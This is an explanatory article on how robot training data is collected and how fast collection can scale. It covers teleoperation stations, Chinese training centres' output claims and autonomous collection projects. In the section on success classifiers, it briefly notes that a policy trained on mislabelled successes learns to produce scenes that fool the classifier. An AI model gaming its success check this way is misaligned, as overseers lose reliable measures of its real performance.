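# Collecting robot training data in the real world, and how fast it can grow

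## What robot training data is and why it has to be collected

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers train a robot's controller on examples instead of programming its movements by hand. The older approach was to write equations for the arm, the object and the contact between them, and have software plan each motion from those equations. That works in controlled settings. But *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source robotics library from Hugging Face, points out that accurate equations for varied settings are hard to derive and take a great deal of expert effort. Learned controllers, by contrast, tend to improve as their training data grows.

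Robot training data consists of recordings of physical actions, and no large public store of these exists. Language model developers could use text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and finds no equivalent stock for robots. People therefore have to make the recordings, using robots or their own hands, and a one-minute task takes at least a minute to record.

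### What one episode contains

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. Researchers also call it a trajectory or, when a person performed the task, a demonstration. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the episodes that the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses. Each episode contains a sequence of observations, a sequence of actions and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". An observation consists of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and an action is a command to the joints or to the gripper at the end of the arm.

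*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical example, ALOHA, a two-armed system built for under $20,000. A person moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy them. Fifty times a second, the system stores a 480-by-640-pixel image from each of four webcams, along with the joint positions of the leaders and followers. The leader positions serve as the action labels, the recorded commands that go with each moment of video. Zhao and colleagues used the leaders' positions rather than the followers' because the difference between the two encodes force. When a gripper presses on something, the follower lags behind the leader, and the motor pushes harder as the lag grows.

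Suppose a person spends one minute folding a towel with such a system. At 50 steps a second, the episode has 3,000 steps. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so two arms need 14 commanded values per step, and the episode holds 3,000 × 14 = 42,000 action numbers. It also holds 12,000 images, or about 11 billion colour values before compression. The images take up nearly all the storage, but the cameras don't record the action numbers.

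The layout changes with the embodiment, which is the robot's particular body, including its arms, joints, grippers and cameras. In *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for testing robot models, each step of a real-robot episode has three images, eight values for the robot's state and eight for the action. Physical Intelligence's robots in *π0* (2024) range from 7 action values for a single arm to 17 for two arms on a moving base. The company's engineers add zeros to the shorter lists to reach a common length of 18, so that one model can train on data from all the robots.

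### Imitation learning, and how small errors grow

A policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded episodes. The training program picks a moment from an episode and feeds the images, joint positions and instruction to the policy, which predicts the next actions. The program compares these with the actions the person commanded, for instance by averaging the squared differences across all 14 values. It then adjusts the policy's internal parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and goes on to another moment. In symbols, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded data, which makes the recorded actions a as probable as possible given the observation o and the instruction ℓ.

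During training, every situation comes from the recordings. Once the policy controls a robot, each action it takes affects the next situation it has to handle. If the gripper closes a few millimetres short of the towel's corner and picks up one layer instead of two, the cloth may hang in a way that no demonstration shows. The policy's next prediction is then less reliable, and a poor prediction takes the robot further from anything in the data.

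Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, for some physical systems, the error a policy accumulates over T steps is at least on the order of Cᵀ times its error on the recorded situations, with C greater than 1. If C were 1.01, ten seconds of towel folding (500 steps) would multiply the error by about 145. This is a worst-case result, and a real arm may behave far better. Still, the comparable growth is much slower or absent in tasks with discrete outputs, such as language modelling.

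One remedy is to predict a chunk of actions and carry it out before predicting again. With one-second chunks, the minute of folding takes 60 decisions instead of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system settles by itself after a disturbance, which low-level position controllers help a robot arm to do. They report that when the system does not settle, no change to the learning algorithm is enough and the data has to change. They add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the episodes contain small departures and the recoveries from them. Zhao and colleagues had decided against noise for fine work, because a jolt while threading a cable tie can ruin the demonstration. I don't think the two positions conflict much, since the experiments with noise include simulated running bodies, which have far more room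 for error than threading a cable tie.

 Either way, a set of flawless demonstrations is an incomplete dataset, and whoever collects the data has to plan for slips and recoveries too.

### Reinforcement learning and vision-language-action models

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π∗0.6* that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. Reinforcement learning instead trains on the robot's own attempts. Each attempt receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. Amin and colleagues first train a second model, the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from success at any moment. An action counts as good if this estimate then improves more than expected, even if the attempt later fails. Their data combines demonstrations, unassisted attempts and interventions, in which a person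 takes over from the policy to correct a mistake.

Most large robot policies are now vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then train it further to output robot actions. Pretraining is the broad first stage, and post-training adapts the result to a specific task or robot. For *π0*, Physical Intelligence pretrained on 68 broadly defined tasks across seven robot configurations, then post-trained with about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. The company wanted the pretraining data to be varied and the post-training data to show a consistent, fluent technique. The varied data is lower quality, but it includes mistakes and unusual situations that a policy has to recover from.

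### Why text and ordinary video do not fill the gap

Text already contains the answers a model has to predict. A training program hides the rest of a passage, has the model predict the next word, and checks it against the original, so one passage yields many examples with no extra work. But the sentence "fold the towel in half" contains none of the 42,000 numbers a robot needs to fold the towel. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg converts the web data used for current vision-language models to about 100,000 years, but even that much data does not supply the missing numbers.

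Web data does help a robot recognise objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026), summarises an experiment in which π0.5's developers removed one source of training data at a time from this successor of π0. Web data mainly helped with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and other environments mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

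Video comes closer because it shows movement, contact and the order of steps. However, *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as action data for robots. Video contains no commands a robot could execute and no readings of the body's own state, and a human hand does not move like a gripper. It also doesn't record force, so a light pinch and a firm one can look the same. Researchers can estimate substitutes for the missing data, such as the 3D position of a hand, the paths of points across the image, or a compact code for what changed between two frames. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), these codes and paths still need to be grounded in real robot actions. Video can therefore reduce how much robot data a developer needs, but the developer still needs some.

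### Hours, episodes and usable hours

Hours measure duration, episodes count attempts, and steps count the times the system stored an observation and an action. A usable hour is an hour of recording that passes quality checks and is used in training. Papers often omit the information needed to convert one unit into another. Kadam and Parsa found a single robot-episode count in only 16 of 43 works on manipulation; several others gave only hours, or phrases such as "thousands of hours".

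The number of episodes is a poor measure of how much data there is, because episodes vary enormously in length. Zhao and colleagues' 50 demonstrations of a task took about ten minutes in total, or 12 seconds each, while the hardest tasks in *π0* take 5 to 20 minutes. A thousand episodes could mean 3.3 hours of recording at 12 seconds each, or 167 hours at ten minutes each. The number of datasets is an even worse measure, because some contain far more episodes than others. In Cadene and colleagues' tally of openly shared data, the cheap SO-100 arm has the most datasets, 5,161, but they contain only 78,510 episodes, while the 588 datasets for the Panda, a research arm, contain 926,776.

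Counting steps is less exact than it looks, because the count depends on how often the system samples. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) recorded at 50 steps a second and then thinned the data to 25, because tiny variations in the joint values had made the policy's output unstable. The open datasets in *π0*'s training mixture typically come from robots that run at 2 to 10 steps a second. One minute of work is therefore 3,000 steps at 50 a second, 1,500 at 25, and between 120 and 600 at the rates typical of the open datasets.

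| Recording | Steps | Values per step | Action numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two arms, 50 steps a second | 3,000 | 14 | 42,000 |
| Two arms, thinned to 25 | 1,500 | 14 | 21,000 |
| One arm, 10 steps a second | 600 | 7 | 4,200 |
| One arm, 2 steps a second | 120 | 7 | 840 |

Physical Intelligence counts its own data for *π0* as 903 million steps, while Kadam and Parsa list the model at about 10,000 hours. At 50 steps a second, 903 million steps would be about 5,000 hours. Robots that record fewer steps per second, or open datasets included in the 10,000 hours, could explain the difference, but we can't tell from the step count alone. Steps also hold different amounts of information. The datasets that *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) describes store from 7 to 24 values for the robot's state, and their images range from 128 by 128 to 480 by 640 pixels.

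Usable hours would be the most informative unit, but they are the hardest to find. Potter believes that only a fraction of the data from remotely controlled robots is useful for training, but he gives no percentage. The fraction depends on the training method. Ai and colleagues keep failed and clumsy episodes, and label them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and when the robot made mistakes. Operators can then ask for fast, high-quality, mistake-free behaviour when the robot is at work. An hour that one developer discards may be usable to another, so the reported total of hours is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from the data.

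### Where the recordings come from

Simulation is the main alternative to real-world data. It can supply millions of episodes, but it is weak on contact and friction. Zhao and colleagues observe that even nudging a cup and prying off its lid involves physics that is hard to model accurately.

Real-world data has five sources. The most direct is teleoperation, in which a person controls a real robot while the system records its sensor readings and movements. The labels fit that robot exactly, but every recording requires both a machine and a person. In autonomous collection, robots attempt tasks and record the results without a person controlling each movement. QT-Opt, an early project of this kind, trained grasping policies on more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

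Egocentric video requires no robot. People wear cameras on the head or chest and record their own hands at work, and software estimates the hand movements, which stand in for motor commands. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) offers roughly 10,300 hours from six cameras, in 412 blocks of about 25 hours each. Cross-embodiment pooling reuses existing recordings by training one model on data from several robot bodies. The best-known pool, Open X-Embodiment, combines more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments and 21 institutions. The remaining source is deployed robots, which send back recordings of the paid or useful work they already do. Goldberg adds this source to the three he sees other researchers pursuing.

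## Collecting data by remote control

A teleoperation station has a robot, cameras, an input device that turns a person's movements into commands, and a computer that stores the commands alongside the images. Recording an hour of data takes at least an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time, and usually several.

### Choosing an interface

Paired arms give the closest control. ALOHA's leaders are robot arms, which account for thousands of dollars of the station's nearly $20,000 cost. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) replaced such leaders with small 3D-printed copies of the robot's joints, at under $300 in parts. The copy bends where the robot bends, so the software only has to read its joint angles and send them to the robot. In the paper's user study, people completed tasks faster and more reliably with these copies than with virtual-reality controllers or a 3D mouse.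 *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses GELLO leaders to drive two six-joint arms on a table, and reports a cost of $8,000 for the station.

Paired arms provide little information about force. ALOHA's recordings contain a trace of it in the gap between the leader and follower arms, but the leader arms give no force feedback, so an operator who closes the gripper on a paper cup has to judge the pressure by watching the cup deform. The policies that Allshire and colleagues train receive three camera images and 14 joint values, with no separate force reading, so they too have to infer how firm a grip is from the images and joint positions.

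Virtual reality is well suited to controlling robots that move more than a pair of arms. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* describes Chen Wenhai, a trainer at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, who wears a headset and a motion-capture suit. A humanoid beside him copies his movements to grind coffee beans, lift a cup and pour hot water. A consumer headset with two controllers costs a few hundred dollars, so the robot accounts for nearly all of the cost. The Wuhan centre paid 350,000 yuan (about $51,000) for each of its humanoids, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026).

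Control through a headset tends to be slow. The software has to find joint angles that bring the robot's hand to the position matching the person's, and a robot with different proportions can't always follow. China Daily's *A special school for humanoid robots* (2026) describes trainers at Beijing's Shijingshan training centre who hold control levers and move slowly while the humanoids mirror them. Long sessions can also cause motion sickness. To reduce it, Allshire and colleagues let operators see the real room behind the simulated robot when they used headsets to record in simulation.

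An ordinary controller doesn't push back when the robot's hand touches a table, so any force data has to come from sensors in the robot. Some centres record this data. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* lists joint angles and grip force among the measurements at Shijingshan. A single number for grip force doesn't show where the fingers touched the object or whether it was starting to slide.

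Hand-guiding needs no input device. A person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task while the motors support only the arm's weight. The person feels every contact directly, but the joint sensors measure the person's push and the object's resistance together. The person's hands also appear in the camera images and will be missing when the policy runs. Because the arm receives no movement commands during guiding, engineers have to use the positions it reached as action labels. This removes the gap between commanded and reached positions, which carries information about force in ALOHA. Guiding two arms at once is awkward, so the method is most practical for short tasks with one arm.

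The work is hard on people whichever device they use. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay on China's robot data industry, the Beijing researcher Jackson Guo told Chen that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motion. With paired arms, operators can now do fine work, such as folding a shirt, that the essay describes as too complex for remote control. The dataset from Allshire and colleagues has 36 folding tasks, including T-shirts and paper planes, and its operators also pulled credit cards out of wallets.

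### Running the station

Collection starts with a list of tasks, and for each one someone has to choose the objects, the starting layout and the condition that counts as finished. Allshire and colleagues vary the objects and layout within each task, because a policy trained on only one cup in one place may fail with a different cup or in a different place. Task names also need care, because two names can describe the same task. Their dataset contains both "sorting legos into containers" and "sort the legos into the containers", which they count as one task.

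The centres in China build whole rooms for this purpose. The Wuhan centre's chief operating officer told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) that it offers 23 simulated settings and more than ten temporary ones. The work within each setting is monotonous. Zhu Kai, general manager of the Shijingshan centre, told The Standard that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an American operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

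Timing is the main technical problem during recording. On the $8,000 station, each arm and camera has its own small program that runs at a fixed rate and publishes its latest reading. A computer's sleep function is too imprecise to keep that rate, so each program sleeps for most of the interval and then checks the clock continuously for the last 300 microseconds. The cameras supply 30 images a second. Allshire and colleagues stack the three camera views into one video file and store joint states and actions in another.

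Video compression keeps the files small, but it makes single images harder to retrieve because most frames store only the changes from earlier ones. The training program reads random moments from thousands of hours of video. Allshire and colleagues therefore place one complete frame in every second of video, at positions the program can calculate in advance. This cut the data the program reads for each moment from 9.75 megabytes to 0.14.

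After each attempt, someone has to reset the scene, for example by putting the towel back in a heap or returning the parcel to the start of the conveyor. These resets take up much of the day when tasks are short. The ALOHA team needed 30 to 60 minutes to record 10 to 20 minutes of data for each task, because of resets and operators' mistakes. That is about 24 seconds of resets and mistakes for each 12-second demonstration. The episodes of Allshire and colleagues average 95 seconds. If each also came with 24 seconds of resets and mistakes, the station would be recording about 80% of the time instead of a third.

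Checking and annotation take place away from the robot. Emirates247 reports that in Wuhan, rows of employees watch the videos and add a label every few seconds, such as "turn left" or "extend arm". At one label every five seconds, 100 hours of recording would need 72,000 labels. Allshire and colleagues annotated 1,552 of their 3,553 hours similarly, dividing episodes into subtasks and describing each one. These labels let a developer train a policy on "pick up the sleeve" as well as "fold the shirt".

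### How bad demonstrations show themselves

Many bad demonstrations succeed at the task, so a check for success does not catch them. Hesitation is a common example. Suppose an operator stops above a cup for two seconds to judge the distance. At 30 steps a second, the recording gains 60 steps in which the labelled action is to stay still. The images at the start and end of the pause look almost the same, so a policy that uses only the current observation has no clear signal for when to continue and may hover above the cup indefinitely.

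Operators also solve the same task in different ways. If one person reaches around a bottle 5 centimetres to the left and another 5 centimetres to the right, a policy that minimises the average squared error will aim for the middle and hit the bottle. Newer policies can represent both routes, but they may switch from one to the other partway. To prevent this, Allshire and colleagues make each new chunk of actions continue from the previous one.

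The same team ran into the problem of differing styles when teaching a policy to fold cardboard boxes. Their general policy never succeeded at the task. They then recorded another 10 hours with operators following a stricter common procedure, but the policy trained on these recordings scored only 24%. It had learned the order of the steps but not the small corrections between them. The team recorded those corrections by having operators take over from the running policy when it struggled. A common procedure therefore helps, but it can't replace recordings of these corrections. The released dataset also includes an anonymous identity number for each operator, so a developer can train a policy to follow one person's style on request.

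Lag is harder to see because the video looks normal. If images reach the computer 100 milliseconds late, each action is stored next to a picture from three frames earlier. A gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 3 centimetres in that time, so the policy learns to close the gripper when the picture shows the object 3 centimetres away. A constant delay does little harm if the policy later runs with the same delay, but a delay that varies from day to day leaves contradictory examples in the data.

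Some faults can be repaired by software, at a cost. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AXIS*, collect demonstrations from people who steer a simulated arm in a web browser, and the raw recordings contain jitter, stalls, corrupted frames and wrong success labels. Their software removes recordings with impossible jumps and failed tasks, cuts out segments without movement, and smooths the rest. To see what smoothing does, they replayed the processed movements in simulation:

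| Version of the recordings | Average jerk | Replays that still succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw, 5 steps a second | 11.6 | 100% |
| Smoothed, 5 steps a second | 2.9 | 91.4% |
| Smoothed and converted to 20 steps a second | 2.2 | 86.2% |

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so a lower value means steadier movement. About one demonstration in seven no longer worked after full processing. Some of the irregular movement presumably served a purpose, such as a small adjustment just before a grasp. Recording demonstrations well at the station is more useful than repairing them thoroughly afterwards.

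### From shift hours to usable hours

A simple formula gives the output of a collection site:

usable hours a day = robots × shift hours × share of time recording × share kept

Resets, breaks, repairs and other interruptions reduce the share of time spent recording. The share kept is the part of the recording that passes quality checks. In Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours of data a day, according to the programme manager Zhang Jia, quoted by Emirates247. If each robot is available for one shift, the site has 46 × 8 = 368 robot-hours a day, of which about 27% become usable data, or 2.2 hours per robot. If all 70 trainers work every day, they put in 560 paid hours, so each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of trainers' time, plus annotators' time.

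The 27% is the product of the last two factors in the formula, and the reported figures don't separate them. The robots could have recorded for 30% of the shift with 90% of the recordings kept, or for 54% with half thrown away. A manager would address too little recording time by speeding up resets or putting two work areas at each robot, but would address too many rejected recordings by giving operators more practice or easier tasks.

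One trainer's account suggests a higher yield. Xinhua reports that Chen Wenhai gets about three and a half usable hours out of an eight-hour day, or 44%, and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. If all 46 robots matched that, the centre would produce about 160 hours a day. The centre's total is lower, perhaps because some robots stand idle, trainers share robots and rotate between jobs, or reviewers reject recordings that a trainer considers usable. Both yields are close to the ALOHA team's one-third, so a yield between a quarter and a half of the shift looks realistic for careful work.

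Later reports on the same centre give its output in pieces of data, or entries, instead of hours. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026), from November, gives 40 trainers and more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. If the daily total were still 100 hours, each piece would average 18 seconds. In February, however, the chief operating officer had put output at over 1 million entries a year, while 20,000 a day makes 5 million over 250 working days. Output may have risen fivefold with fewer trainers, or the centre may have started to count differently, for instance by cutting long recordings into short clips. China Daily (2026) reports that a centre in Henan province claims up to 50,000 entries a day from nearly 70 collectors, which is one entry per collector every 40 seconds of an eight-hour shift. That figure can't be compared with Wuhan's hours without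 knowing how long each entry is.

Claims in hours can also differ widely, as those for the Shijingshan centre show. It has 100 humanoids and nearly 200 trainers. A robot there can generate about four hours of data a day, according to Wang Song, technical director of the robot maker Leju, in People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*. At that rate, 100 robots would generate 400 hours a day, or 100,000 hours in a year of 250 working days. In August 2026, however, Zhu Kai put the centre's annual output at 29,000 hours, as The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* reports. China Daily (2025) reported an October 2025 forecast of 5,000 hours a month, or 60,000 a year, for a Beijing training ground that is apparently the same one.

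| Site and source | Reported output | Usable hours per robot per day |
|---|---|---:|
| Wuhan, 46 robots, Emirates247 | about 100 hours a day | 2.2 |
| Shijingshan, 100 robots, People's Daily Online | about 4 hours per robot a day | 4.0 |
| Shijingshan, 100 robots, The Business Times | 29,000 hours a year | 0.8 (1.2 on working days) |
| Beijing forecast, assuming 100 robots, China Daily | 5,000 hours a month | 1.7 (2.4 on working days) |

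Rejected recordings can't explain the gap at Shijingshan, because Zhu also reports that 99% of individual collection tasks pass. The four-hour figure is probably what a robot produces on a good day, while the annual total includes days when robots were broken, waiting for new tasks or without a trainer. It may also include months before the centre was fully running. If 200 trainers worked eight-hour shifts for 250 days, the centre would have paid for about 14 hours of work for each of its 29,000 hours of data. The annual total is the safer basis for planning, since it includes the interruptions. All these figures come from people who work for the centres or their owners, and Leju owns a third of the Shijingshan centre.

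Buildings add to the cost. The Wuhan site cost 200 million yuan, according to Emirates247. If it produces 100 usable hours a day, 250 days a year, for ten years, that adds 800 yuan (about $116) to the cost of each hour, before wages. A private company would find this hard to justify, and most of the money is public. Local governments want to attract robot makers, and shared sites save those firms money. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a robot company in Hangzhou, says in Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) that training data for a single application could previously cost tens of millions of yuan.

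The number of sites has grown quickly. The research firm Interact Analysis counted 64 centres in operation at the end of April 2026, according to The Business Times, and a report cited by Xinhua puts the number above 70 at the end of June, with more than 40 others planned or under construction. The centres have also become important customers for robot makers. According to Emirates247, analysts at Bernstein estimate that sales for data collection made up about a fifth of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. A new centre may therefore benefit a local robot maker even if its recordings turn out to be of little use. Researchers and engineers in the field told Emirates247 that the technological gains are still unclear.

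Quality rules are arriving after much of the construction of these centres. Xinhua reported in September that an industry standard for these datasets, drafted by more than 40 organisations, was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It could help if it makes centres report hours, episode lengths and rejection rates in the same way. For example, the 99% pass rate at Shijingshan is hard to interpret without knowing whether a slow, hesitant episode passes.

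### Adding operators, robots and places

The formula has no term for variety, and the early large projects differ mainly in how they handled it. In *RoboTurk* (2018), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford tried to add people without adding equipment. Remote workers watched a robot arm in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone through the air. The arm was simulated, so each worker could have one. The workers recorded 137.5 hours of data in 22 hours of system use, so about six people were working at once on average. This produced just over 2,200 successful demonstrations.

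That comes to 225 seconds of recording for each success, on tasks that take 15 to 120 seconds, so failed and slow attempts must have taken up much of the time. Phones were about as fast as virtual-reality controllers, and people could finish tasks almost as well over poor internet connections. This is reassuring about remote work, but only about whether people can cope with a delay, and the recorded images and actions still have to line up.

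A follow-up in 2019 used three real arms. Over one week, 54 people recorded 111 hours, or 5.3 hours per arm per day. That is higher than any figure from China, partly because it counts all recordings, not just those that would pass a quality check. Remote access let people take turns on the same arm, so each arm could be used for longer than one person's shift. But only three people could record at once, however many had a phone.

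*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google collected data with its own fleet of 13 mobile robots. Over 17 months in office kitchens, operators standing nearby with virtual-reality controllers recorded about 130,000 episodes of more than 700 tasks. This is about 590 episodes per robot per month, or 28 per working day. Wang Song claims 120 tasks per robot per day for Shijingshan, over four times as many. Google's pace shows that a research fleet can need many months to collect data, even with a large company behind it. The data was consistent because one organisation controlled the robots and the procedure, but nearly all of it came from a few kitchens.

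DROID (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and collected data in as many places as possible. Thirteen institutions built the same station, with a single Franka arm on a movable desk. Over 12 months, 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe recorded 76,000 episodes in 564 scenes, for a total of 350 hours, or seven hours per person. That is a very low yield of usable hours, but most of the effort went into moving the station and setting it up in new rooms, which a training centre with fixed mock kitchens doesn't do. An hour of data spread over many homes and offices may prepare a policy better for unfamiliar places than an hour from one room.

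Allshire and colleagues describe DROID's tasks as still simple and largely single-step, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. AgiBot World, a later public dataset from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has longer tasks that use two arms. It contains about 3,000 hours of data on roughly 200 tasks, collected with a robot that Allshire and colleagues price at $30,000.

### Cheaper stations and simulated arms

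The dataset from Allshire and colleagues, called ABC-130K, reached a similar size on the $8,000 station. It contains 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours, which they describe as the largest open teleoperation dataset to date. A previous open dataset on the same arms had 720 hours and 28 tasks. The new one gives each kind of task a substantial amount of time:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Hours | Hours per task |
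|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picking and placing | 67 | 793 | 12 |
| Precise picking and placing | 39 | 736 | 19 |
| Folding | 36 | 883 | 25 |
| Inserting and removing | 19 | 441 | 23 |
| Using tools | 16 | 321 | 20 |
| Sorting | 8 | 205 | 26 |
| Tying and untying | 10 | 175 | 18 |

The 46 humanoids in Wuhan cost about $2.3 million at the reported price, enough to buy about 290 of these stations. But those stations would need at least 290 operators on every shift, plus people to check and annotate the recordings. At that scale, wages and floor space would limit output more than the price of robots. Humanoids can also collect data that these stations can't, because a fixed pair of arms can't walk to a shelf or open a heavy door.

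The low-cost stations also provide less variety in location. White walls on three sides of each station keep visual disturbances out of the tests but expose the policy to few different backgrounds. Allshire and colleagues acknowledge this and report that many of their policies still work outside the enclosure. Their dataset therefore covers skilled hand movements well and unfamiliar rooms less well, roughly the reverse of DROID.

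By the centres' own figures, ABC-130K's 3,553 hours is not a lot. Wuhan would produce that many usable hours in about 36 days. Shijingshan would take about 45 days at its annual rate, or nine days at four hours per robot. But outside researchers can download ABC-130K, count the hours, and test whether a policy trained on them works.

AXIS uses no physical robot. As in the first RoboTurk experiment, users steer a simulated arm, here a Franka Research 3 with a simple gripper. The physics simulation runs in the browser, so they need no special hardware or software. Zhao and colleagues report 207 tasks and more than 50,000 trajectories. At the peak, users completed about 15,000 verified attempts in a day, more than the 12,000 tasks that Wang Song claims for Shijingshan's 100 robots.

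In simulation, a program can also check whether each demonstration succeeded, and a more detailed simulator can replay the movements with different lighting, camera angles, object weights and friction. One recording can then produce several training examples. But the simulator still calculates all the forces, and the user feels none of them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the robot model π0.5 further on their data, its success rate rose from 83.9% to 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus, which is also a simulated test. This is good evidence that browser users can produce useful demonstrations, but weaker evidence that those demonstrations help robots handle real objects that bend, stick or slip.

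## Letting robots collect data on their own

With remote control, each hour of recorded data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. When robots collect data autonomously, software chooses the movements while people set up the workspace, replace the objects and deal with breakdowns. One person can then look after several robots, and a robot working at an enclosed bin can run overnight. However, most early attempts fail, and engineers have to automate judgements that an operator makes easily, such as whether a cup is on the plate or next to it.

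### The collection loop

Autonomous collection is a loop. Software chooses a task, the robot attempts it using its current policy, an automatic test checks the outcome, and the robot or another machine resets the scene. The computer stores each episode with its outcome, and engineers periodically retrain the policy on all the stored episodes. A better policy succeeds more often, so the next batch contains more successes to learn from.

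A robot facing a bin of objects can always try to pick something up, but a robot driving around an office needs a way to choose a task. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for this. One model lists the objects in a camera image, and another suggests things to do with them. An older method, which pairs a random verb with a visible object, produces tasks such as "open keyboard". Only 52% of its proposals were feasible, compared with 83% for the language model. A further check compares each proposal with written rules, for instance that the robot has one arm and must not lift anything heavier than a book. In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 were unsuitable. The check caught 17 of these, and human operators rejected the other 14.

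A robot collecting data on its own needs a policy that succeeds at least occasionally, since otherwise it has no successes to learn from. It also needs objects within reach. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), the robots picked from metal bins with sloped sides so that objects wouldn't wedge in the corners. In a later project, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), robots emptying a bin often failed on the last few objects, which were small and had slid into a corner the gripper couldn't reach. If nobody is there to move such an object, the robot can go on recording failures for hours.

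Robots also wear out, and safety limits can stop them. After several months, the gripper fingers on Levine and colleagues' arms had visibly different shapes. Their policy still worked because it kept correcting the arm's movements from the camera image, but a policy that planned each grasp from a single image did worse. Ahn and colleagues' robots pause whenever the force on a joint passes a threshold. This protects people and equipment, but someone then has to find out why the robot stopped.

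Judging success is easy for grasping. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), Pinto and Gupta had the robot lift the object 20 centimetres and then read the force sensor in its gripper. Levine and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart. This test missed thin objects, so the robot also compared photos of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it was holding.

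Most other tasks have no such convenient measurement. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained an image classifier to judge success from the final scene in 12 lifting and placing tasks. People spent about 30 minutes per task filming successes and near misses, changing the lighting and objects between takes. They then kept labelling pictures from the robots until they had about 5,000 per task. The classifier also needed two extra cameras, because even a person often couldn't tell from one view whether the robot had succeeded.

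When success is rare, even a low error rate can make a substantial share of the classifier's reported successes wrong. For lifting a bottle, it accepted about 1% of failures and missed about 5% of successes on images from a robot left out of its training. Only 430 of those 6,472 images showed a success. The classifier therefore accepted about 60 of the 6,042 failures and about 409 of the successes, so roughly one reported success in eight was wrong. A policy trained on these labels partly learns to produce scenes that the classifier mislabels as successes.

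Resetting a grasping task takes a second, because the robot can drop the object back into the bin. The MT-Opt team joined two bins with a motorised hinge, which shuffled the contents and tipped them back to the starting side after each round. Ahn and colleagues' mobile robots could drive to another table, although a supervisor sometimes rearranged the scene by hand. Other tasks are harder to reset. A robot that folds towels needs a second skill to crumple them again, and a robot that pours coffee needs someone to refill the pot.

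### From one robot to arm farms

The main experiments grew quickly in scale, but their results measure different things:

| Project | Robots | Attempts | Period | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 1 | 50,567 | 700 robot hours | 38% of model-guided grasps succeeded |
| Levine and colleagues | 6 to 14 | about 800,000 | 2 months | 80% on new objects |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, QT-Opt | 7 | about 608,000 | 4 months for the first 580,000 | 96% on new objects |
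| Kalashnikov and colleagues, MT-Opt | 7 | about 800,000 | 16 months | 58% average over 12 tasks |
| Ahn and colleagues, AutoRT | 53, with over 20 at once | about 77,000 | 7 months | 23% of attempts succeeded |

Pinto and Gupta used a single two-armed Baxter robot at Carnegie Mellon University. In each trial, software found an area of the table with objects in it, picked a random point and gripper angle, and closed the gripper there. The robot ran for 8 to 10 hours a day and attempted a grasp about every 50 seconds. Objects sometimes bounced off the table, so the researchers kept it cluttered to make sure there was always something to grasp.

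Random grasps succeeded 8% of the time. Pinto and Gupta used the results to train a network to predict, from a small patch of the image, which of 18 gripper angles would work there. When this network chose the grasps, 38% succeeded. Its 7,307 attempts produced 2,807 successes, almost as many as the 3,245 from 40,287 random attempts. If the attempts took equally long, retraining during collection produced about five times as many successful grasps per hour of robot time.

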